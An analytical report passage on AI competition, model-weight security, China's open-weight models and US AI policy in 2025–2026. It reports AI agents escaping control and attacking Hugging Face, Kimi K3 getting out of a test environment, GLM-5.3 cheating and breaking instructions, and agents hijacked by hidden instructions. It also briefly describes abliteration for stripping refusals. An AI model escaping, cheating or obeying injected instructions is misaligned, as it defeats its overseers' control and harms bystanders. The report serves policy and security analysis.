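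The companies also reacted differently. Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. It still moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused some less essential training, according to 北京商报. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the two companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Yet OpenAI paused in August without any such assurance, so competition evidently did not prevent a short pause once the danger had become public and expensive.

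On balance, the evidence suggests that pressure to release models on time probably helped keep monitoring weak, and that misjudgement and poor communication then allowed this weakness to lead to an attack. A stronger conclusion would require knowing what managers and staff told each other between June 27 and July 7. California's lawsuit could reveal those messages if the court orders OpenAI to hand them over.

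## Protecting models from theft

In July 2026 OpenAI failed to keep its own AI agents inside its computers. Developers also have to keep thieves from copying their models' weights. Competition affects this precaution differently, because a theft would hurt the developer as well as everyone else.

### What a thief gains

A thief avoids nearly all the cost of building a frontier model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. Leading developers now spend billions of dollars to stay ahead, and a single theft could give a rival the resulting model.

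The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. When a customer asks for help with a weapon, the developer's filters can block the answer and the developer can close the account, but the filters are separate from the weights, so a thief can run the model without them. The model's training to refuse such requests is part of the weights, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledges that further training can probably remove such safeguards easily. A company also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

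Theft matters more if the stolen model can do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with help from security staff at several frontier developers, is designed mainly for a company close to automating such research. A thief could use that company's model to build better ones, and so might keep up with the company long after the stolen copy was out of date. Losing its lead could also make the company less cautious, as in the 2013 race model.

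A developer that guards its model weights can still lose part of its lead if its research know-how is stolen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it can be conveyed in a short conversation. Weights are easier to guard because they are very large files that few people need to copy.

### RAND's five security levels

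RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products, login with more than a password |
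| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, records of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors, four layers |
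| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervision of everyone with access, extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

More layers of security help because attackers must defeat all of them. If each layer independently stops 80 percent of attempts, two layers let through 4 percent and four let through 0.16 percent. Real layers are rarely this independent. A forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure computer could let an attacker bypass every layer, which is why RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

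RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. Existing products could not defend a system connected to the internet against a determined and capable state, and companies would probably need help from the national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures for the upper levels are therefore informed guesses.

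### What security costs in speed

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a model's weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access to them falls to the low tens, though others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Under that limit, everyone else would have to use software that returns the model's answers without exposing its weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need more direct access than that, and many of them work on safety, so strict security can slow safety research too.

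In the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the most sensitive computers have no connection to the outside world and run only code that has passed tests and received a digital signature. Researchers used to changing a few lines and trying again at once would have to wait. Each protected group of computers has to stay in one building, and staff have to carry large transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. This might rule out training one model across several distant sites. The draft suggests a speculative alternative in which the sites could exchange updates once a day.

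Serving customers is harder still, because the model must always be online. The draft covers only development and use inside the company. If a developer must keep its weights in a few heavily guarded data centres, it can't rent computers wherever they are cheapest or let customers run the model on their own machines. It would have to charge more or accept a lower profit.

Some measures are less disruptive, such as limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights, which Anthropic has begun to do. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in 27 minutes at ten gigabits per second, but at ten megabits per second it would take more than 18 days, giving the company time to notice. Customers might never notice the limit, because text answers take up so little space. RAND's experts disagreed sharply even about this measure, with some calling it extremely useful and others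 calling it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Security also needs people and time. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 standard to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its staff. Buildings and chips with the right protections take years to plan, so Thiergart and colleagues want developers to start preparing now. By 2028 or 2029, developers could then move to level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. A company that skips this preparation can develop models faster today, but it won't be able to add the protection quickly when it needs it.

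### Why developers protect themselves, and where they stop

When AI agents attack a bystander, most of the harm falls outside the company that built them. A theft costs the developer part of its lead, so rivalry gives it a selfish reason to pay for security. In an invented example, a theft would cost the company $100 billion and everyone together, including the company, $1 trillion. The company can buy two upgrades, one after the other:

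| | Chance of theft | Cost | Expected benefit to the company | Expected benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First upgrade | Falls from 5% to 1% | $2 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion |
| Second upgrade | Falls from 1% to 0.5% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |

The company buys the first upgrade without any law or public pressure. It declines the second, although the total benefit is more than twice the cost.

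How much the company loses also depends on the thief. A competitor that sells the stolen model takes customers away, but a terrorist group that uses it for an attack doesn't. A foreign intelligence service might use it secretly for years. RAND's government experts said that the public never learned of most of the major state operations they knew about, and a theft that stays secret doesn't damage a company's reputation. A company's own incentive to protect its models is therefore likely to be weakest against some of the most dangerous thieves.

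Developers don't always build even the protection that would pay for itself. OpenAI had as much to lose from theft as any developer, yet outside researchers found serious flaws in its systems in 2026. Managers may underestimate the chance of a theft or prefer to have staff work on the next release. A developer that publishes its weights has chosen to give up this protection.

Work on preventing theft can also reduce the risk of losing control of a model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers as a kind of insider, and think that most defences against state attackers would also help against it. However, their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for that danger, and preventing the weights from being copied out would not necessarily stop agents from attacking another company over the internet.

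### What developers say they meet

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company's previous standard was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. For ASL-3, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, because Anthropic expects models at this level to add little to the harm such states can already do. That reasoning applies better to weapons than to commercial or military research, where a state might gain a great deal from a stolen model.

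Anthropic added the exclusion of sophisticated insiders about a week before the release and called the change a minor revision. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Employees without such access remain covered.

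The company's first reason was that the kind of weapons catastrophe it had in mind would require many people to get access to an unguarded model. It thought a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone was more likely to cause that than a theft by one of a few employees. Its second reason was that, for models that automate research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require a theft.

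The first reason is fairly strong, although a stolen model can also spread to many people. The second leaves out theft by a rival or a state to speed up its own research, which is the main case in the draft standard. Keeping insiders in scope also helps stop outsiders, according to RAND, because outside attackers often pose as employees or take over their devices. RAND includes disgruntled employees at level 3. By that measure, Anthropic's revised standard resembles level 3 for most outside attackers but falls short of it for staff with access to the weights.

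Anthropic did not mention competition. The timing would fit Anthropic finding that it could not meet its own standard before a launch, which under its policy would have meant stopgaps or a delay. But a company also first has to compare such a standard closely with its actual systems in the weeks before a launch. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic's security staff had found by then, so they can't tell whether the change corrected an unrealistic rule or kept the release on schedule.

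Critics have since questioned whether Anthropic meets even the narrower standard. A November 2025 post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, but the post argues that this protection probably doesn't extend to spies at those cloud companies. An Anthropic employee replied that the May revision had clarified that the policy doesn't cover this threat. The post bases its argument on the policy's wording and how cloud computing works, and reports no theft.

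Better evidence is hard to get. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a contributor to the draft standard says that companies' current security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND allows weights only on servers from level 2 upwards, so a company that does this would fail a fairly basic requirement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says that the public version leaves out some details of the company's protections to avoid helping attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but secrecy also prevents customers and investors from rewarding whichever company has the best security, so competition can do little to improve security.

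### State help and compulsory standards

Governments know more than companies about foreign intelligence operations, and they can investigate job applicants in ways that private employers can't. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff clearance as the closest private substitute, but they leave open whether this would be enough. The alternatives they list are classified contracts, shared intelligence and new legal powers. But such help would tie a company more closely to a government that may also have to regulate it. RAND adds that a company is much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services use their powers against people at home.

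Help alone would not make a company buy the second upgrade in the example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for a law requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights, hire testers to try to break in, and work with the government against major attackers. He had earlier favoured laws that only made companies disclose what they do, because rules written too soon might demand the wrong precautions. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and wants the government to go further than President Trump's June executive order.

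His earlier worry still applies to the details. A law that lists particular security products could soon be out of date. A law that specifies which attackers a company must withstand, as RAND's levels do, leaves room for new methods but is harder to enforce, because nobody can directly observe whether a system would survive an attack by a foreign state. Regularly hiring experts to try to break in is a reasonable compromise, though it reveals little about whether the system would withstand attackers with more skill and money than the testers.

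Another objection is that such rules favour large companies. If good security costs $300 million a year, it takes up 1 percent of a $30 billion annual budget but 30 percent of a $1 billion one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these rules, because it already pays for much of what the law would require and some of its competitors may not. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay includes a threshold of more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. This would exempt most start-ups, but the danger of a theft depends on what the model can do, not on its owner's budget. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. A government that wanted both security and new competitors could pay part of the cost for smaller companies or let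 them share a guarded data centre.

A compulsory security standard would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that security creates among domestic developers, because every large developer would lose time to the same precautions. The usual argument against regulating AI in one country, that it doesn't slow foreign developers, is weaker for security because the foreign rivals that might gain from the delay are also among the most likely to steal the model.

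## China's low-cost models, state support and safety rules

Among foreign rivals, American developers worry most about Chinese companies, several of which give away the kind of model weights that American companies try to guard. On January 20, 2025, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download the weights, change them and use them in a product.

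### DeepSeek's R1 and the price war

R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model on sale at the time, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8 percent for R1 and 79.2 percent for o1 on a difficult American school mathematics contest. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence that a rival's launch can change a developer's schedule. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, within days, but Altman had promised it for about that time before R1 came out, so its release doesn't show that OpenAI cut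 any tests short.

Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from official devices. These governments were worried about personal data and Chinese access to it. Their measures did not restrict what people could do with the downloaded weights.

DeepSeek's launch paper for R1 described a final training stage meant to make the model's answers helpful and harmless. It reported no tests of whether the model could help people make weapons, attack computers, or might escape control. A version published in the journal *Nature* that September added safety results, mostly about harmful answers. DeepSeek rated the model without filters about as safe as OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and safer with the filters used on DeepSeek's own service. People who download the weights don't get those filters.

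Chinese developers were already in a price war by May 2024. After an earlier DeepSeek model undercut the market, Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97 percent and Baidu made two models free. When a model's weights are open, any company with suitable servers can offer it, so its price tends to fall further, towards the cost of running it.

Testing a model costs about the same however little customers pay. Suppose a developer has sales of $100 million and spends $70 million on running its models. That leaves $30 million for everything else, including $5 million for safety tests. If a rival forces the developer to cut prices by a fifth and customers use its models as much as before, it has $10 million left, and the tests take up half of that instead of a sixth. Even if the lower price leads customers to use the models 50 percent more, running costs rise too, and only $15 million remains.

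Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, had sales of $105 million in 2025, about a fortieth of OpenAI's sales in 2024. The Z.ai figure comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models. But investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, so it could probably have raised money for safety tests if its managers had wanted them.

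The idea that low prices leave no money for safety fits DeepSeek even less well. DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund that funded it without conditions, according to *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, a review of the year. It therefore faced less investor pressure than most of its rivals when it released R1, but still published little about the model's dangers.

A shortage of chips may limit Chinese developers more than a shortage of money. The United States restricts sales of the best chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. Every safety test uses chips that developers could instead use to train the next model or serve customers.

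### Safeguards on a model that anyone can download

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. One way is to train the model further. Another, called abliteration, is to compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that goes with refusing, and edit the weights to suppress it. CAISI therefore treats its refusal tests as showing only how easily someone could misuse a model through prompts.

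Low prices help attackers too. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

Open weights also help defenders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Companies can run such a model without sending confidential data to anyone, and researchers can study how it works. These benefits are much the same if the developer spends a few months testing the model before publishing its weights, so they are a better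 argument for open models than for quick releases.

### What the state pays for

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme, announced in August 2025, aims to bring AI into science, manufacturing, consumer products and public services. It sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan encourages open-source communities and calls for better security, but sets no comparable target for security.

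Public money supports the same goals. A national AI investment fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Cities give companies vouchers that pay part of their computing costs, and Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers in 2025. Late that year, Reuters reported that officials had told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

State encouragement was only one reason Chinese companies turned to open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT came within two months of each other in 2022, and Chinese developers scrambled to catch up. Many began by building on Meta's open models. Publishing the weights can also help a company short of chips win users abroad without running the model for them.

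In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a subsidy large enough to put one developer too far ahead to catch can make a race safer, while a modest one can make it more dangerous by keeping developers close together. China mostly spreads its support over many companies. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the main question is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one developer to match the United States. That might reduce competition inside China, but it would also bring the chosen company level with the American leaders, and the model predicts the most pressure to cut corners when competitors are level.

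### Rules on content and rules on catastrophes

Most of China's binding AI rules concern what chatbots tell the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to people in China have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and many have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 calls for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a refusal rate of at least 95 percent on test questions that a model should refuse. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes how developers combine keyword filters with training in approved values.

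A company can become good at this without learning whether its model could take over a power station's computers. The rules also don't apply to models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's accident began during internal use. But they gave regulators practice in examining products before launch, which could help if officials decided to test for dangerous abilities the same way.

| Measure | Main subject | Legal force |
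|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | What public services may produce | Binding |
| Industry safety commitments, December 2024 | Testing, security and transparency | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised in 2025 and 2026 | AI risks in general, including loss of control | Guidance |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Detecting, stopping and correcting improper behaviour | Guidance from regulators |
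| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Transfers of 23 AI technologies abroad | Binding once final |

In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to look for weaknesses, but faced no penalty for breaking these promises.

The framework is more explicit about catastrophe. The Straits Times reports that even the first version, in 2024, warned that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a principle. Chinese regulators had therefore been writing about loss of control for two years when the third version came out in September 2026, although *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke,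 2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, describes it as an addition in that version.

Government-linked testers have looked at such dangers but published little. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, the research institute CAICT has a benchmark that covers a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The benchmark's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). CAICT has found serious risks in other tests, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT published most of those results without naming the models. Customers therefore can't use them to choose the more careful company.

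Liability law adds a moderate incentive. Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that a Supreme People's Court opinion on AI makes companies liable for harm from generative AI software only if they were at fault. Under the official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. A victim still has to show what a careful developer would have done, which is difficult when few developers publish their precautions.

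The draft export controls of October 16 are also more about who gets a technology than how dangerous it is. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, they cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of a model through a website or app. They exempt technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. Requiring a licence would give officials a chance to stop a dangerous release, but the simplified procedure applies to open models, which are the hardest to control once released.

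### What outside tests found

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated office. The same model was also much easier to jailbreak, or trick with a prompt into getting around its refusals.

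*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a more recent model from the Beijing company Moonshot. The testers asked the model to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, and to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Test | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
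| Chrome flaws used to run any code the attacker wants | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable: 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Kimi K3: step 17; GLM-5.2: step 11 | Most capable: step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never hindered it. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected organisations.

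CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it is not a neutral judge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also scores models on how often they repeat Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. But it publishes its methods and has reported results that favour Chinese companies. In July 2026 it found that no publicly known attack could hijack GLM-5.2. The model also refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, though it never refused to write working attacks when the task did not look malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

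That comparison is also a little unequal, because CAISI ran the Chinese models from their downloaded weights, without any filters their makers may use online, and ran the American models with their filters on. An attacker would face the same difference, since only the Chinese models can be downloaded, but the comparison doesn't show how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models in general ability, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months. UK AISI, which has less reason to exaggerate an American lead, got similar results. It measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. If the gap stays that short, defenders have about half a year to fix the flaws a closed model can exploit before anyone can download a similar model.

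GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, narrowed the gap further. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, a private testing company, also saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks, break its instructions and cheat. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this skilled would speed up attacks. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, which gives him a reason to say so, but the Japanese result supports his warning. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives a less worried assessment based on Kimi K3's failures with the Chrome flaws, but those failures are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, a different and newer model.

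There is less evidence about loss of control. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment in August. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a model would need to escape human control.

### Who publishes safety tests

Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. She uses the figure to describe the Chinese industry but gives no comparable American figure. It also covers nearly six years of releases, presumably including many small models that needed no test for catastrophic risks.

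Counting safety frameworks is fairer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all published one. DeepSeek published its first on December 3, 2026. Other Chinese developers have recently taken steps of their own, though most concern a single model:

| Developer | Recent step |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Published an 81-page safety document for Hy4, with outside tests for the most serious risks |
| DeepSeek | Paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
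| Moonshot | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | Delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and released them in stages |
| Alibaba | Added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept the stronger version closed |
| MiniMax | Removed some abilities from the public version of M4 |

Z.ai's delay is the clearest case of a company giving up speed. The company planned to spend about two weeks on security tests and stronger safeguards, and to offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users. A researcher told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Two weeks is short, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for only about two months, and Z.ai had far less money.

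Companies may also have commercial or national motives for some of these steps. Alibaba can charge for access to a model it keeps closed. MiniMax reported that M4 could break some published encryption methods and attack the company's own systems. According to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, MiniMax offers the withheld abilities to approved research institutions in China. This restriction keeps the abilities from criminals, but also from foreign competitors and governments.

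DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, a model is at L1 if it is less capable than the best open-weight model in the area concerned, L2 if it equals or beats that model, and L3 if it reaches the level of the best closed models. An internal committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and L3. At L3 the company must also show a margin between the remaining risk and a red line. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek tests every model it plans to publish as an attacker would use it, without the online service's filters.

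The levels depend on what competitors have released. If DeepSeek has a model that can hack as well as the best closed models, it is at L3. If the closed models then improve and another company publishes a model that hacks as well as DeepSeek's, DeepSeek's model drops to L2. Once somebody publishes a better one, it drops to L1, where the committee no longer has to approve it, though it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reply that attackers would use the other company's model anyway. But if several developers follow this rule, the least careful one decides what the rest may publish, as with the rival clauses in American frameworks. The committee also includes managers from the product and operations teams, and 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

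### Competition, state control and caution

Many American critics say that Chinese developers neglect catastrophic risks because they are rushing. The price war and the small number of safety reports are consistent with this, but American companies are also rushing and publish more safety reports, so haste alone doesn't explain the difference. Chinese developers also had a reason to worry less, since a model eight months behind the leading American ones adds little to what attackers can already do. This reason is weaker for open-weight models, because attackers can run them without the filters and monitoring that older American models still have.

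The timing also suggests that competition isn't the main explanation. Chinese developers began to delay and restrict models in the second half of 2026, when competition was as strong as ever and their models had become good at hacking. They seem to have reacted to this danger, criticism from abroad and signals from their own government. Competition probably did more harm indirectly, by making open weights the best way for companies with few chips to win users.

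China's record only partly supports the opposite claim, that its government can impose caution faster than the American one because it doesn't need to win over courts, voters or a divided legislature. China was faster on content, with rules that took effect less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But it has so far been slower than California to regulate catastrophic risks. California's law has been in force since January 2026, while Chinese officials have only recently announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

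The delay looks deliberate, since officials had described the danger in 2024 and had the power to act. They also want AI in most of the economy by 2027 and Chinese models in use around the world. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Regulators issued the stricter framework that same month. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

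Thorbecke argues that the Communist Party's wish to stay in control will make it take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, whatever officials say in public. This is plausible, but the same motive gives the Party less reason to prevent harm to people in other countries. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September about the threat American models pose to China's infrastructure, and the export controls mostly protect Chinese technology. China may therefore regulate AI agents strictly at home while leaving companies fairly free to publish weights that anyone abroad can misuse. One test will be whether the planned law requires an independent check for dangerous abilities before a developer releases its weights.

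## American AI strategy from January 2025 to August 2026

On January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* gives the legal history). Biden's order had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights to the government. This requirement was the main federal duty on frontier developers that dealt with catastrophic risk.

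Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, suspend or rewrite anything that conflicted with that policy, and produce an action plan within 180 days. The new order mentions safe AI only where it cites the title of Biden's order.

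The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The change of government therefore explains the repeal better than the release of DeepSeek's model on the same day.

### Vance in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris, the successor to a 2023 meeting on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." (The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He set out four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers (Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025). More than 60 countries signed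 the summit's closing statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

Preventing catastrophes was not among the four priorities, but Vance said his approach didn't mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it to strengthen their armies and spy agencies, and promised to stop them (transcript in Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). So the administration regarded AI as dangerous from the start, but mainly in the hands of foreign governments.

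### The AI Safety Institute's new name

The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and develop ways of testing them. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

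The center kept much of its work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It would now also assess Chinese and other foreign systems, including any hidden backdoors. The examples of demonstrable risks did not include loss of control, and people disagreed in mid-2025 about whether it was one.

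Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the reform "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick promised both to uphold security standards and to free innovators from them.

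MacKenzie's description fits the center's testing, but the center also had to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help secure American dominance of AI standards. This task can conflict with testing, because staff who find a dangerous ability in an American model work for an office that also promotes American models abroad. Amba Kak warned about this double role. The center could not make a developer hand over a model or delay a release.

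### What the Action Plan dropped and kept

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23 under the title *Winning the Race*, is more mixed than its title suggests. On regulation, it continues the approach of January and February. The plan directs agencies to look for rules that hinder AI and to consider withholding AI-related money from states with burdensome laws. It also directs the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden in case they burdened innovation, and NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risks.

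None of those three subjects is a catastrophic risk in the sense used here. The more important omission is that the plan didn't restore any duty on developers to test their models or share the results. On several catastrophic risks, though, it kept or expanded the government's own work:

| Subject | What the plan kept or added | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | CAISI tests frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons, and agencies recruit more AI researchers | Developers take part by choice |
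| Biosecurity | Federally funded research institutions must use DNA suppliers that screen orders and check customers, with enforcement | Privately funded laboratories are outside the rule |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | A research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also covering control and robustness | No budget or deadline |
| Cybersecurity | A centre for sharing warnings about AI-related threats, and plans for responding to AI incidents | Mostly guidance and information |
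| Theft | Help for developers against hackers and disloyal insiders, and standards for data centres that can resist the most capable states | The data-centre standards are for military and intelligence use |

The plan's biosecurity rule is stricter than letting suppliers vouch for themselves, an approach the plan explicitly rejects. Its data-centre standard resembles RAND's highest security level, which no company could reach in 2024.

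The plan justifies funding interpretability research on military grounds. Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and an army can't rely on a system whose behaviour it can't predict. Strategic rivalry is leading to safety research here, which fits Dafoe's point that competitors will fund safety work that helps them win. Rivalry gives less reason to expect them to take precautions that only slow them down.

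### Leadership as a security measure

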